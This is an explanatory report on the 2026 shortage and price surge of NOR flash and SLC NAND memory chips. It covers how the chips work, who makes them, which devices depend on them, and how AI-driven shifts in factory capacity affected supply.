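# The 2026 shortage of NOR flash and SLC NAND memory chips

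## What NOR flash and SLC NAND are and who makes them

NOR flash and SLC NAND are two kinds of flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power goes off. Cars, routers, factory controllers, medical devices and servers use them to store start-up code and data that must not be lost. Both are small, cheap and old-fashioned by the standards of modern memory. But TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm that tracks the memory market, estimates in *Contract Prices Surged More Than 100% in 1H26* (2026) that average contract prices rose 100–120% for NOR flash and 130–150% for SLC NAND in the first half of 2026.

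Analysts disagree about the cause of the shortage. Some emphasize that memory makers have moved factory capacity to more profitable chips for AI. Others point to the number of small NOR flash and SLC NAND chips that AI equipment uses. Still others stress stockpiling, which tends to amplify upturns in a market with a long history of booms and slumps. The chips' wiring and age explain much of why they are hard to replace and why so few companies make them.

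### How a flash cell stores a bit

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra gate. In an ordinary transistor, current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, when the voltage on a third terminal, the gate, is high enough. A flash cell has a second gate beneath the first, surrounded by insulator. Engineers call it a floating gate because it has no electrical connection. Electrons pushed onto it stay for years because they can't easily escape through the insulator.

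The negative charge of the electrons stored in a cell works against the voltage on the upper gate, so a charged cell needs a higher gate voltage to conduct than an erased one. To read the cell, the chip applies a voltage between those two voltages. An erased cell conducts, which counts as a 1, and a charged cell does not, which counts as a 0.

Programming a cell pushes electrons onto the floating gate, and erasing it pulls them off. Both operations force electrons through the insulator, which damages it slightly each time, so flash wears out. The chip can turn chosen 1s into 0s, but it can only turn 0s back into 1s a whole block at a time, so changing a stored byte often means erasing and rewriting the whole block.

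*行業概覽* ("Industry Overview"), a chapter of the Hong Kong listing application of XTX Technology, a Chinese designer of both chips, gives measured values for two NOR processes. With ETOX, the long-established floating-gate process, programming a page takes 0.3 to 0.4 milliseconds and erasing a 64-kilobyte block takes about 250 milliseconds. A cell survives roughly 100,000 cycles of programming and erasing, and holds its data for about 20 years at 25 °C. NORD, a newer Chinese process, cuts the block erase time to about 2.8 milliseconds and doubles the number of cycles a cell survives.

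### Parallel wiring, series wiring

NOR and NAND flash store a bit in the same way but connect their cells differently. Blocks and Files' *More storage supply chain pain incoming* describes NOR cells as connected in parallel: each cell's drain connects directly to a bit line, the wire that carries the reading out, and the sources share a common line. The chip can therefore access any cell without involving its neighbours. In NAND, the cells form a chain, and only the ends connect to the outside. To read one cell, the chip has to switch on all the others in the chain so that they pass the current along.

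NOR and NAND flash take their names from logic gates. In NOR flash, any one conducting cell pulls the bit line low, just as any one high input pulls a NOR gate's output low. NAND flash connects its cells in a chain, which pulls the bit line low only when every cell in it conducts.

Most of the practical differences follow from this. A NOR chip can fetch a byte from any address in about a tenth of a microsecond. A NAND chip is slower because it senses a weak current through a long chain, so it compensates by reading thousands of chains at once. It reads a whole page at a time, commonly 2,048 bytes in SLC NAND, and each page takes some tens of microseconds to arrive. This suits reading large files better than fetching single bytes. NAND also writes faster, because it programs a whole page together, and it erases a block in a few milliseconds, compared with a quarter of a second for the ETOX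 NOR figure above.

Series wiring saves space as well. Each NOR cell needs access to a bulky metal contact, whereas a NAND chain shares its contacts among dozens of cells. As a rule of thumb, a NOR cell takes up about 10F² and a NAND cell about 4F², where F is the smallest feature a process can print. The two types are also made on different processes. GigaDevice, a Beijing chip designer that sells both, makes its most advanced NOR at 45 nanometres and most of its SLC NAND at 24, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026). By the rule of thumb, a bit of NOR would occupy about 20,000 square nanometres and a bit of SLC NAND about 2,300, nearly a ninefold difference before counting the surrounding circuitry. Silicon area accounts for most of the cost of making a memory chip, so NAND is a much cheaper way to store a lot of data.

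### Running code in place

Devices still use NOR despite its cost because a processor can run a program directly from it, which is called execute-in-place. When a device powers up, its working memory (DRAM) is empty and often not yet configured. The processor starts at a fixed address, which the hardware maps to the NOR chip. It reads an instruction of a few bytes from the chip, executes it, and reads the next. This code sets up the DRAM early on. A large system then usually copies the rest of its software into DRAM, which is faster, while a small one may keep running from NOR and need no DRAM at all.

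A processor cannot easily run code directly from NAND, because NAND delivers whole pages that may contain wrong bits, which must be corrected before use. A device that starts from NAND needs a small program built into the processor to copy the first pages into internal memory, correct them, and then run the copy. Many devices work this way, but starting from NOR is simpler and faster. TrendForce names the ability to run code directly from the chip, called execute-in-place, together with reliability, as the core of NOR's value.

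### One bit per cell, or several

SLC (single-level cell) NAND stores one bit in each memory cell, while mainstream NAND stores more. A chip must distinguish two levels of charge to store one bit per cell, four to store two bits (MLC), eight to store three (TLC) and sixteen to store four (QLC). If the levels are evenly spaced across the same range of threshold voltages, the gap between neighbouring levels is a third as wide in MLC as in SLC, a seventh as wide in TLC and a fifteenth as wide in QLC.

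The capacity is nearly free, in that the same silicon holds two, three or four times as much. The price is margin for error. A small leak of electrons that an SLC cell would never notice can push a QLC cell into the next level, and worn insulator leaks more. Typical ratings, which vary a good deal from product to product, look like this:

| Kind | Bits per cell | Charge levels | Typical program/erase cycles |
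|---|---|---|---|
| SLC | 1 | 2 | about 100,000 |
| MLC | 2 | 4 | 3,000–10,000 |
| TLC | 3 | 8 | 1,000–3,000 |
| QLC | 4 | 16 | several hundred to about 1,000 |

All NAND needs error correction. The chip stores spare bits beside each page, and a decoder uses them to find and correct errors. For SLC, it is usually enough to correct between one and eight wrong bits in every 512 bytes, which a simple circuit can do. Denser kinds need much stronger codes and a controller powerful enough to run them. Makers commonly rate SLC NAND to retain data for around ten years, while a heavily used TLC or QLC cell may hold its charge for a much shorter time without power. These differences matter more than the cost per gigabyte for an industrial controller left unattended in a hot cabinet.

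With a bare SLC NAND chip, the device's own processor and software mostly handle error correction, track bad blocks and spread the wear, although some newer chips take over part of this work. The alternative is eMMC, a package that combines NAND with a controller that does these jobs, so the device can use it much like a small disk. The NAND inside is generally a denser type, so eMMC offers more storage for the money than SLC NAND but less endurance. The device maker also has no control over the controller's internal workings.

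The industry measures NOR flash and SLC NAND capacities in bits. Eight bits make a byte, so a 256 Mb NOR chip holds 32 megabytes and a 4 Gb SLC NAND chip holds 512 megabytes. GigaDevice sells NOR chips from 512 Kb to 2 Gb (64 kilobytes to 256 megabytes) and SLC NAND chips from 1 Gb to 8 Gb (128 megabytes to 1 gigabyte), all of which hold less than a cheap USB stick.

### Why they stayed on old processes

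NOR flash and SLC NAND are both made on mature processes, which are older manufacturing technologies with larger features. This is partly because of physics. A smaller floating gate holds fewer electrons, so losing a few matters more. The insulator beneath the gate also cannot get much thinner without letting the charge leak away within the product's life. Customers who buy these chips for their reliability also have little reason to want a denser but less reliable version.

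NOR also has its own limit on how far it can shrink. Programming a conventional NOR cell involves driving a current through its transistor hard enough that some electrons jump over the insulator onto the floating gate. The jump takes a little over three electronvolts, which is set by the materials and stays the same as the cell shrinks. The voltage across the transistor therefore has to stay above about three volts, and if the channel is too short, current leaks through it at that voltage. NAND avoids this limit because its electrons tunnel through the insulator under a strong field from the gate. GigaDevice says it was among the first to mass-produce 45-nanometre NOR of the common serial type, in 2025. Makers of computer processors had reached the same nominal dimension in about 2007.

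SLC NAND has shrunk further. XTX's *行業概覽* puts mainstream SLC NAND between 20 and 40 nanometres, with the next generation below 20. Unlike the rest of NAND, it has not moved to three dimensions. Mainstream NAND makers got past the limits of flat cells by stacking them. NAND's series wiring suits stacking because a chain of cells can run vertically through the layers and still need contacts only at its ends. A modern 3D NAND chip often holds a terabit, 256 times as much as a 4 Gb chip. Building a 4 Gb chip on such a process would make little sense, since the supporting circuits would take up most of the chip. NOR is difficult to stack because every cell in every layer would need its own connection to a bit line, the feature that makes NOR useful. Macronix, a Taiwanese maker, has been developing a 3D NOR chip, but it is not yet a source of supply.

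Chipmakers and their customers also had little economic reason to hurry to a newer manufacturing process. Much of the equipment on an old production line has already paid for itself, which is a large part of why such cheap chips can be profitable. Customers in cars and industry want the same part for many years, and a new process means repeating qualification, the testing a chip must pass before it can be used in a given product.

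### The market before the shortage

The markets for NOR flash and SLC NAND are small. GigaDevice's *Application Proof* for its Hong Kong listing cites estimates by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that put 2024 sales at $2.8 billion for NOR flash and $2.3 billion for SLC NAND. XTX's *行業概覽* cites another consultancy's estimates of $2.8 billion and $2.1 billion, out of $68.4 billion for all flash. The estimates agree closely, though some caution is warranted because each consultancy was working for a company about to sell shares.

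All memory chips brought in $169.1 billion that year, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report March 2025* (2025). NOR and SLC NAND together made up about 3% of that total. Memory other than flash brought in around $100 billion, nearly all of it from DRAM. The gap has since widened. TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) puts the whole memory market at $706 billion in 2026, with DRAM and NAND making up 99% of it and NOR and all other types the remaining 1%.

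For 2025, the last year before the steep price rises, GigaDevice cites estimates of $3.1 billion for NOR and $2.7 billion for SLC NAND. *Memory Chip Prices Surge as XTX Technology Rides Momentum* (Bai, 2026) cites a much higher 2025 figure for SLC NAND, $5.1 billion, from a later XTX filing. That is about double what XTX's earlier application projected, and too far from the other estimates to be ordinary error, so it probably reflects a wider definition of the market. The $2.7 billion estimate fits better with the 2024 data, on which the two consultancies agree.

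Two or three years before the shortage, there were too many of both kinds of chip. Both consultancies show sales falling in 2023, to $2.2 billion for NOR and $1.6 billion for SLC NAND, before recovering in 2024. Winbond, a Taiwanese maker, cut output at its Taichung factory by 30–40% during the slump, and DIGITIMES reported in August 2023 that the company had narrowed the cut to less than 20%.

Published accounts differ on who leads in NOR. Blocks and Files calls Macronix the main supplier. TrendForce's September 2026 research, as reported by 蘇 (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk in *NOR Flash缺貨延燒！高容量價格恐再漲110% 最大推手是它們*, puts Winbond first and GigaDevice second. The 2024 revenues in GigaDevice's *Application Proof* confirm TrendForce's ranking. The filing identifies competitors only by letter, but its notes give each one's founding year, headquarters and line of business, which leave little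 doubt about who they are. For instance, "Company A" is a listed Taiwanese chipmaker founded in 1987, which fits Winbond, and "Company B" is a Taiwanese specialist in non-volatile memory founded in 1989, which fits Macronix. All the names in this table except GigaDevice's are inferred this way.

| Maker | NOR revenue, 2024 (share) | SLC NAND revenue, 2024 (share) | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
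| Winbond (Taiwan) | $757m (27.4%) | $252m (10.9%) | own factories |
| GigaDevice (China) | $512m (18.5%) | $50m (2.2%) | contract manufacturers |
| Macronix (Taiwan) | $478m (17.3%) | $130m (5.6%) | own factories |
| Kioxia (Japan) | outside the top three | $813m (35.2%) | own factories |
| Micron (US) | outside the top three | $539m (23.3%) | own factories |
| SkyHigh Memory (Hong Kong) | outside the top three | $201m (8.7%) | contract manufacturers |

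Macronix was third, with less than two-thirds of Winbond's NOR revenue. Winbond's lead is likely to grow, because in September 2026 it agreed to buy the German chipmaker Infineon's NOR business and a line of ferroelectric memory for $1.12 billion in cash. Han (2026), in *Winbond cements server NOR lead with Infineon deal*, expects the deal to also make Winbond the largest supplier of NOR to the car industry.

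The three leading NOR suppliers are specialists for whom this kind of chip is a main business. In SLC NAND, Kioxia and Micron, both large makers of mainstream memory, together held 58.5% of the market in 2024, but it was a sideline for each of them. Kioxia's SLC NAND revenue for all of 2024 was about a quarter of its total NAND revenue for the last three months of 2025, which TrendForce (2026) reported as $3.31 billion. A company in that position can stop making SLC NAND with little harm to its own business and remove a third of the world's supply.

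The makers also differ in whether they own factories. Companies that run their own plants sold $3.5 billion of the two chips in 2024, while "fabless" companies, which design chips and pay a contract manufacturer (a foundry) to produce them, sold $1.4 billion, according to XTX's *行業概覽*. The fabless share had risen from 21% in 2020 to 29%. GigaDevice is by far the largest fabless company, and XTX is another. A company that owns its plants can decide what each production line makes, but it bears the cost of an idle one. A fabless company depends on its foundry for wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, and has to bid for them against the foundry's other customers. Changing foundries takes time. GigaDevice moved part of its NOR production to plants outside China in 2026, and 蘇 reports that the settling-in period held back its output in the first half of the year.

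### How buyers pay

Makers sell most memory at contract prices, which they agree with regular customers for a month or a quarter at a time. The spot price is the price for immediate delivery, often through a trader. It covers a smaller volume and can change from day to day. When orders exceed what a maker can produce, it may put customers on allocation, shipping each of them only part of what they ordered. Even a buyer with a signed contract and an agreed price can then run short. TrendForce lists NOR flash among the first memory products to go on allocation in 2026.

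## Which products depend on these chips

A device that runs software has to keep its start-up code while the power is off. PCs store it in a NOR flash chip, fibre broadband boxes often store it in an SLC NAND chip, and many other products use one or both. The chip is among the cheaper parts on the board, but the manufacturer can't finish the product without it. A shortage in a market worth a few billion dollars has therefore come to threaten what Stokel-Walker (2026), in *NOR Flash and SLC NAND production are under threat*, called "everyday electronics".

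Macronix's *Third Quarter 2025 Results* (2025) give a rough idea of who buys NOR. Computers accounted for 37% of the company's NOR revenue, communications equipment (including phones) for 19%, cars for 19%, and consumer electronics for 7%. The other 18% came from industrial, medical, aerospace and defence customers. Macronix sells only about a sixth of the world's NOR, so the mix for the whole market may well differ.

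Trade reports tend to name sectors, such as "automotive", without specifying which chip does what. Chipmakers' selection guides list the products each chip suits, but don't give volumes. The strongest evidence comes from people who have opened a device and identified the parts. Home routers are especially well documented because hobbyists open them to install their own software.

### How a home router starts

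The Asus RT-AC58U is a dual-band home router that contains both kinds of chip. OpenWrt's *ASUS RT-AC58U / RT-ACRH13 / RT-AC1300UHP*, a page from a project that writes a free operating system for routers, gives its memory layout and a timed log of its start-up. Freifunk Franken's *ipq40xx*, a software change that added support for the router, lists the parts:

- a Qualcomm IPQ4018 processor
- a 16 Mb (2-megabyte) Macronix NOR chip, the MX25L1606E
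- a 1 Gb (128-megabyte) Winbond NAND chip, the W25N01GV
- a 128-megabyte DRAM chip, the NT5CC64M16GP-DI.

The distributor's listing in Arrow's *Winbond Electronics W25N01GVZEIG TR Flash* confirms that the NAND chip is SLC, rated for 100,000 program and erase cycles.

When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program that Qualcomm built permanently into it. This program detects the flash within two thousandths of a second, copies the first bootloader from the NOR into a small memory inside the processor, and checks the copy. It starts the bootloader 0.69 seconds after power-on.

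The first bootloader mainly gets the DRAM working. It reads a 419-byte description of the board, sets the DRAM's parameters and adjusts its timing. At 0.98 seconds it begins copying more software from the NOR into the DRAM. It copies 269 kilobytes of security software, then 469 kilobytes of U-Boot, a widely used open-source bootloader. The NOR delivers about 2 megabytes a second, and the first bootloader finishes at 1.36 seconds.

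U-Boot, now running from DRAM, checks the NAND. In the logged start-up, it found all 1,024 blocks good and reserved ten to replace any that fail later. It then reads the calibration data for the Wi-Fi radios, waits about three seconds so that someone at a connected terminal can interrupt, and copies a 24-megabyte Linux image from the NAND into DRAM. The compressed kernel, the core of the operating system, takes up 2.1 megabytes of the image, and the file system takes up nearly all the rest. U-Boot unpacks the kernel and starts it. From then on, the processor runs its programs from DRAM and uses the NAND for files and settings.

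Losing the contents of the NOR does more damage than losing those of the NAND, even though the NOR has 1/64 of the capacity and is a quarter empty. The NAND has room for two copies of the operating system, and U-Boot refreshes the second from the first. If both are lost, U-Boot enters a recovery mode and accepts a new copy over a network cable. Losing the calibration data is worse, because it can leave the router without working Wi-Fi. If the bootloaders in the NOR are lost, the router has no software left to repair itself with.

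pingmymind's *Anatomy of a Brick* (2026) describes this kind of failure in a cheap TP-Link router that keeps everything in one 64 Mb Winbond NOR chip. The owner had installed a firmware file that lacked the bootloader, the radio calibration and the network addresses, and the router then had nothing valid to start from. Repairing it meant clipping an external programmer onto the chip to read its contents and rebuild them.

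The Asus router's processor copies each stage of its main software into faster memory before running it, rather than using execute-in-place. Starting from NOR still keeps the program built into the processor simple.

Other routers use NOR and NAND differently. OpenWrt's *NETGEAR R6300 v1* lists a Macronix NOR chip from the same family and a 1 Gb Samsung NAND chip. Difuse's *Commit graph*, a record of changes to router software, lists the I-O DATA WN-DAX3000GR, a Wi-Fi 6 model, with a single 1 Gb Macronix NAND chip and no NOR. According to OpenWrt's *D-Link DIR-853 Rev A1*, two versions of the DIR-853 store their software in NOR and a third stores it in NAND.

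The OpenWrt One, a Wi-Fi 6 router for developers, reverses the Asus arrangement. OpenWrt lists it with 2 Gb of NAND and 128 Mb of NOR. It normally starts from the NAND, which holds U-Boot and Linux, while the NOR holds a write-protected recovery bootloader, according to Banana Pi's *BananaPi OpenWRT One*. The NOR also stores the Wi-Fi calibration data and network addresses, according to Simons (2025), in *[PATCH v3 01/13] arm64*, so the router uses it for more than recovery.

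A router's designer can choose NOR flash, SLC NAND, or both. Switching after production begins is much harder because the two chips need different software and often a different board.

### Computers

A PC motherboard stores its start-up firmware, still widely known as the BIOS, in a small NOR chip that usually has eight pins. The firmware tests and configures the hardware, then loads the operating system from the solid-state drive, which uses 3D NAND. If the BIOS chip is missing or its contents are corrupt, the computer doesn't start, as Tom's Hardware's *Why AMD motherboards now come with bigger BIOS chips* explains.

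BIOS chips of 16 or 32 megabytes (128 or 256 Mb) were normal a few years ago, and some newer AMD boards have 64 megabytes (512 Mb). The chip has to hold code for every processor the board supports. When AMD launched its Zen 3 processors, many existing boards had only 16 megabytes, and their makers had to drop support for older processors to fit the code for the new ones. Some also replaced graphical menus with plain text.

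Motherboards do not always need the larger chips. Four Asus boards shown in January 2026 have 64 megabytes, twice as much as their predecessors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Asus adds 64MB ROM to Strix Neo AM5 motherboards following Gigabyte*. Asus intends the extra space for future processors and for now uses some of it to store Wi-Fi drivers. These let a new PC get online while its owner installs Windows, but the PC would start without them.

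Winbond (2026) also lists NOR chips of 1 to 8 Mb for PCs and notebooks in its product selection guide. These are far too small to hold a modern BIOS, so they presumably go into secondary parts such as webcams and touchpads. If so, a single laptop may depend on several NOR chips. Servers, including AI servers, also boot from NOR.

The role of SLC NAND in computers is less clear. TrendForce says that enterprise servers use it for operating-system boot drives and for buffers that absorb heavy writing. But GigaDevice's largest SLC NAND chip holds one gigabyte, and a modern server operating system needs several times that. Ordinary server boot drives use 3D NAND. TrendForce may mean special-purpose drives that combine many SLC chips, or the small separate computer that manages a server remotely. Either way, its claim is weak evidence that servers in general need low-capacity SLC NAND.

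### Broadband, television and other home electronics

Fibre and DSL boxes have hardware similar to a router's, and many include a router. Winbond offers SLC NAND of 1 to 8 Gb to store the operating system in both. For boxes that receive home internet over a 5G mobile network, it also sells packages that combine the NAND with DRAM to save board space. The smallest has 1 Gb of NAND and 512 Mb of DRAM, and the largest has 8 Gb of each. Without its NAND, any of these boxes could run at most a bootloader, and the customer would have no connection.

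Set-top boxes use SLC NAND from 512 Mb to 8 Gb for the same purpose. Smart televisions normally use eMMC instead, because their large operating systems and apps need several gigabytes. Newer streaming boxes often use eMMC too. DIGITIMES reports that Macronix is targeting the low-capacity end of the eMMC market, with parts of 4 to 32 Gb (half a gigabyte to 4 gigabytes) for consumer electronics, industrial control and cars.

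A phone that keeps its operating system and photographs in 3D NAND may still need a NOR chip for its screen. OLED pixels differ slightly in brightness, which would make the image look uneven if left uncorrected, so the manufacturer measures each panel and stores corrections for it in a small flash chip. Winbond lists 8 to 256 Mb NOR chips for OLED displays.

Cameras use both NOR flash and SLC NAND. Winbond's NOR for cameras ranges from 1 Mb to 2 Gb, and its SLC NAND for network cameras and video doorbells ranges from 1 to 8 Gb. These chips hold the camera's software, while the recordings go to a memory card, a hard disk or a remote server. A battery-powered doorbell especially needs fast memory because it sleeps until someone arrives and must start before the visitor leaves. Winbond's fastest NAND for doorbells can deliver 240 megabytes a second, which would load a software image the size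 of the Asus router's in a tenth of a second.

Wireless earbuds need firmware to produce sound, and they normally store it in NOR flash because they have no room for DRAM and can run code directly from the NOR chip. Winbond's NOR chips for earbuds and wearables range from 8 to 256 Mb. Winbond's *High-Performance and Low-Power Serial Memory Solutions* describes a 256 Mb chip in a package 4 millimetres square, a size that usually holds at most 128 Mb. Battery life also matters, and the 64 Mb chip in EDACafe's *Winbond extends code storage capacity of its ultra-low power 1.2V SPI NOR* runs at 1.2 volts and, by Winbond's figures, uses a third less power in operation than an equivalent 1.8-volt part.

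Printers typically need NOR flash for their control software. Winbond offers NOR in sizes from 1 Mb to 2 Gb, and it also lists SLC NAND for office machines that print, scan and copy. Card payment terminals also use SLC NAND and, like printers, cannot work until their software has loaded.

Smart-home devices are the hardest group to classify. A hub or smart speaker is a small Linux computer that may use SLC NAND. Many plugs, bulbs and sensors use a microcontroller, a chip that combines a processor with working memory and often its own flash. If the flash is on the same piece of silicon, the device doesn't need a separate NOR or SLC NAND chip. But the ESP32, a very common Wi-Fi microcontroller, usually runs its program from a separate serial NOR chip. Espressif's *Winbond's New Low-Voltage NOR Flash Memories Designed Around ESP32* (2017) announced low-voltage NOR chips for use with the ESP32.

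Counting the visible chips in an opened device would also miss some NOR demand. Winbond sells NOR as bare pieces of silicon, which other chipmakers put into the same package as their own processors. The board then appears to carry a microcontroller and no flash, though the microcontroller's supplier still had to buy NOR.

Macronix also makes read-only memory, whose contents it fixes at the factory. Taipei Times (2025) reports that these chips go mainly into Nintendo's Switch consoles. They bring in a good share of Macronix's revenue, but they are neither NOR flash nor SLC NAND.

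### Vehicles

Cars use both chips in driver displays and driver-assistance systems. Winbond lists a family of fast NOR chips, from 64 Mb to 2 Gb, for driver assistance, driver monitoring, instrument clusters, digital cockpits, cameras and gateways, which are computers that pass messages between a car's internal networks. It lists its automotive SLC NAND, from 512 Mb to 8 Gb, for many of the same uses, as well as for video event recorders and radio links between vehicles. The distributor Mouser's page *Winbond QspiNAND Flash Memory* also lists driver assistance, instrument clusters and infotainment as uses for serial SLC NAND.

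Some products use both types of chip because each suits a different job. NOR helps a device start quickly, while NAND's faster writing helps when a car downloads new software over a mobile network. A car's cockpit system may therefore store its bootloader in NOR and the software that draws the display in NAND, much as the router divides its storage.

Drivers expect a car to be ready when they turn it on, and regulators sometimes require it. Under US rules, for example, a new car must display the view behind it within two seconds of the driver selecting reverse. Winbond's fast NOR can deliver up to 400 megabytes a second, compared with 66 for its ordinary NOR, so a full 256 Mb chip takes less than a tenth of a second to read instead of half a second. If the instrument cluster's chip is missing, the dashboard stays dark, and the manufacturer can hardly sell the car.

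Heat is the other constraint. Winbond's automotive NOR works at up to 125 °C and its automotive NAND at up to 105 or 115 °C. The company rates the automotive NAND for only 10,000 program and erase cycles, a tenth of its figure for the industrial versions. TrendForce's *Niche Demand and MLC Migration to Drive SLC NAND Prices up 120–170%* (2026) repeats the usual figure of 100,000 cycles for SLC NAND, but that is too high for the memory in some cars.

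Many of the electronic systems in a car use neither chip. The controllers for windows, seats and door locks generally run on microcontrollers with built-in flash. Maps, music and apps need far more space than SLC NAND offers, so infotainment systems store them in eMMC or a faster equivalent.

But the first of these exceptions is shrinking. Conventional flash is difficult to build into processors finer than about 28 nanometres. As carmakers combine the work of many small controllers in a few powerful processors, the start-up code has to move to a separate chip, often a NOR chip. TrendForce also says that the growing size of driver-assistance and digital-cockpit software is pushing carmakers towards high-density NOR.

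### Factories, meters and networks

Factories run much of their machinery with programmable logic controllers, rugged computers that read sensors and operate motors and valves. Mouser lists these controllers, operator panels, smart meters and industrial network equipment as uses for Winbond's serial SLC NAND, which comes in sizes from 512 Mb to 8 Gb. In a controller, the NAND can hold the operating system, the factory's control program and a record of events. If the controller can't load the operating system or control program, its part of the production line stops.

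Endurance only partly explains why such equipment uses SLC NAND. The router's 128-megabyte chip, rated for 100,000 cycles, can withstand about 13 terabytes of writes if the software spreads the wear evenly. A 4-gigabyte eMMC whose cells last only 3,000 cycles can withstand about 12 terabytes because it has many more cells. Data retention without power and heat tolerance are better reasons to choose SLC. Even so, some industrial products use eMMC, and simple ones use only the flash inside a microcontroller.

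Smart meters can contain either NOR flash or SLC NAND. Winbond recommends NOR of 1 to 32 Mb with very low standby current for "smart energy" products. The low current suits a gas or water meter that must run for years on a battery. An electricity meter has a power supply and may store more data, so SLC NAND is a reasonable fit. Without its memory, a meter could not run its program or keep the readings the utility uses for billing.

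Winbond lists the same fast NOR for robots that it sells for cars, in capacities from 64 Mb to 2 Gb. TrendForce emphasizes SLC NAND instead, saying smart-factory equipment and autonomous mobile machines use it to start their real-time operating systems quickly. These systems guarantee a response within a fixed time, which is necessary for a machine that moves near people. The two accounts are compatible because a robot contains many boards. Each joint may have a small controller with built-in flash, while the central computer that plans movement requires a separate flash chip.

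Some of these machines now run AI models themselves instead of sending data to a remote server. TrendForce says the firmware of such "edge AI" devices used to need only tens of megabytes and is growing several-fold, which raises demand for NOR of 256 Mb and above. A 256 Mb chip holds 32 megabytes, which is enough for a model that recognizes a spoken command or spots a faulty part in a picture, but a sizable language model would need other storage.

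Network switches direct traffic between computers in an office or data centre. Winbond names them as a use for SLC NAND of 1 to 8 Gb and for packages that stack a NOR chip and a NAND chip. A switch that uses these chips starts much as the Asus router does. Large data-centre switches often keep their main operating system on a solid-state drive instead and use NOR only for the first stage of startup. A switch cannot start without its boot chip, which cuts off every machine connected through it.

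### Medical imaging, space and defence

Many of these systems contain FPGAs, chips whose circuits the designer can reconfigure. Medical scanners use FPGAs to process signals from their detectors, and satellites and radars use them to handle radio signals. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so they must reload it from flash at every start before they can work. Winbond lists FPGAs as an application for NOR flash of up to 2 Gb.

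Infineon's *1 Gb (128 MB) serial NOR flash* (2026) describes a chip for space and military electronics that works from −55 to 125 °C and tolerates a total radiation dose above 100 kilorads. Infineon also rates its stored bits as immune to flips caused by heavy ions, the fast atomic nuclei that strike electronics in space. The chip should retain data for ten years at 125 °C, but at that temperature it survives only 1,000 cycles of programming and erasing. That is ample for start-up code or an FPGA configuration that engineers change a few times during a mission, but the chip would be poorly suited to recording measurements all day.

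Satellite ground terminals aren't exposed to the radiation that satellites face, and their electronics are more like a broadband box's than a satellite's. TrendForce counts satellite communications among the steady users of NOR but doesn't separate spacecraft from ground equipment. A terminal needs start-up code like any other networked device, and its maker can store that code in NOR, SLC NAND or eMMC.

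The evidence for medical imaging is more general. TrendForce overstates the case when it calls SLC NAND the only technology that retains data long and reliably enough for medical imaging, aerospace and defence, since Infineon's chip does this with NOR. SLC NAND is more plausibly the cheapest suitable choice when a scanner needs hundreds of megabytes for software and settings. The scans go to ordinary drives and hospital servers. Winbond lists medical devices, aerospace and defence among the industries that need its promise to keep selected parts available for at least ten years, so these customers evidently buy its memory over long periods.

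TrendForce reports that industrial, automotive and networking customers who can't get enough MLC NAND have also begun to switch to 4 and 8 Gb SLC NAND. An 8 Gb chip holds one gigabyte, so the switch only suits products that don't need much storage.

The densities in the table are either ranges that makers offer or sizes found in actual products. A dash means the sources give no density.

| Product group | Chip | Density | What the chip does |
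|---|---|---|---|
| PC motherboards | NOR | 128–512 Mb | Starts the computer |
| Home routers | NOR | 16–128 Mb | Holds the bootloader, or all the software in simple models |
| | SLC NAND | 1–2 Gb | Holds the operating system and settings |
| Fibre, DSL and 5G broadband boxes | SLC NAND | 1–8 Gb | Holds the operating system |
| Set-top boxes | SLC NAND | 512 Mb–8 Gb | Holds the operating system |
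| Smart televisions | usually eMMC | several gigabytes | Holds the operating system and apps |
| OLED screens | NOR | 8–256 Mb | Stores brightness corrections |
| Cameras and video doorbells | NOR | 1 Mb–2 Gb | Holds the control software |
| | SLC NAND | 1–8 Gb | Holds a larger operating system |
| Earbuds and wearables | NOR | 8–256 Mb | Holds the program, which can run in place |
| Printers | NOR | 1 Mb–2 Gb | Holds the control software |
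| Smart-home devices | NOR, or flash inside the microcontroller | 1–32 Mb for small NOR-based devices | Holds the program |
| Driver assistance, digital cockpits and instrument clusters | NOR | 64 Mb–2 Gb | Starts the system quickly |
| | SLC NAND | 512 Mb–8 Gb | Holds larger software and updates |
| Programmable controllers and operator panels | SLC NAND | 512 Mb–8 Gb | Holds the operating system, control program and logs |
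| Smart meters | NOR | 1–32 Mb | Holds the program |
| | SLC NAND | 512 Mb–8 Gb | Holds larger software and stored readings |
| Robots | NOR | 64 Mb–2 Gb | Starts the main computer |
| | SLC NAND | – | Holds the real-time operating system |
| Network switches | SLC NAND, often with NOR | 1–8 Gb (NAND) | Holds the bootloader and operating system |
| Medical imaging | SLC NAND | – | Holds software and settings |
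| Satellites and defence electronics | NOR | 1 Gb in Infineon's part | Holds start-up code and FPGA configurations |

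## The view that AI memory has taken the factory capacity

Memory makers with limited factory space tend to use it for whatever earns most, and in 2026 that is memory for AI data centres. TrendForce explained the shortage this way in June 2026, writing that major suppliers were giving priority to HBM, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI processors, and to 3D NAND with many layers, which left less mature-process capacity for NOR flash and SLC NAND. Stokel-Walker took the same view in Tom's Hardware in September, describing the two chips as the latest products to become scarce because the AI build-out is shifting production to more lucrative ones.

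Most of the reported changes involve MLC NAND, rather than a direct switch from making NOR flash to making HBM. MLC NAND stores two bits per cell and is neither one of the two scarce chips nor AI memory. Samsung closed the plant that made it to make room for DRAM, and other large makers declined to make up the lost supply. Some buyers then turned to SLC NAND, while Macronix moved production out of NOR flash to make MLC NAND for sale.

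### Samsung's last 2D NAND line

Samsung closed Line 12 at Hwaseong, south of Seoul, where it made its remaining 2D NAND. The line produced 80,000 to 100,000 12-inch wafers a month, according to a report by the Korean outlet The Elec cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Ends Last 2D NAND Line as Early as March* (2026). That is at least three times the 12-inch capacity of Macronix, a leading NOR maker. Macronix's entire 12-inch capacity is about 25,000 wafers a month, according to *旺宏NAND eMMC供不應求推升獲利 砸378億元擴產* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese investment magazine 理財周刊.

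Samsung had been the largest supplier of MLC NAND. In March 2025 it announced that it would stop making the chips, with final shipments in June 2026, according to TrendForce's *MLC NAND Flash Shifts to a Niche Market as Major Suppliers Exit* (2026). *삼성전자, 화성 '엔드팹' 가동 준비…D램 출하량 확대 탄력* (장, 2026) reports that Samsung decided on the plant's conversion around the middle of 2025, began it in the second half of that year, and had no 2D NAND capacity left by July 2026.

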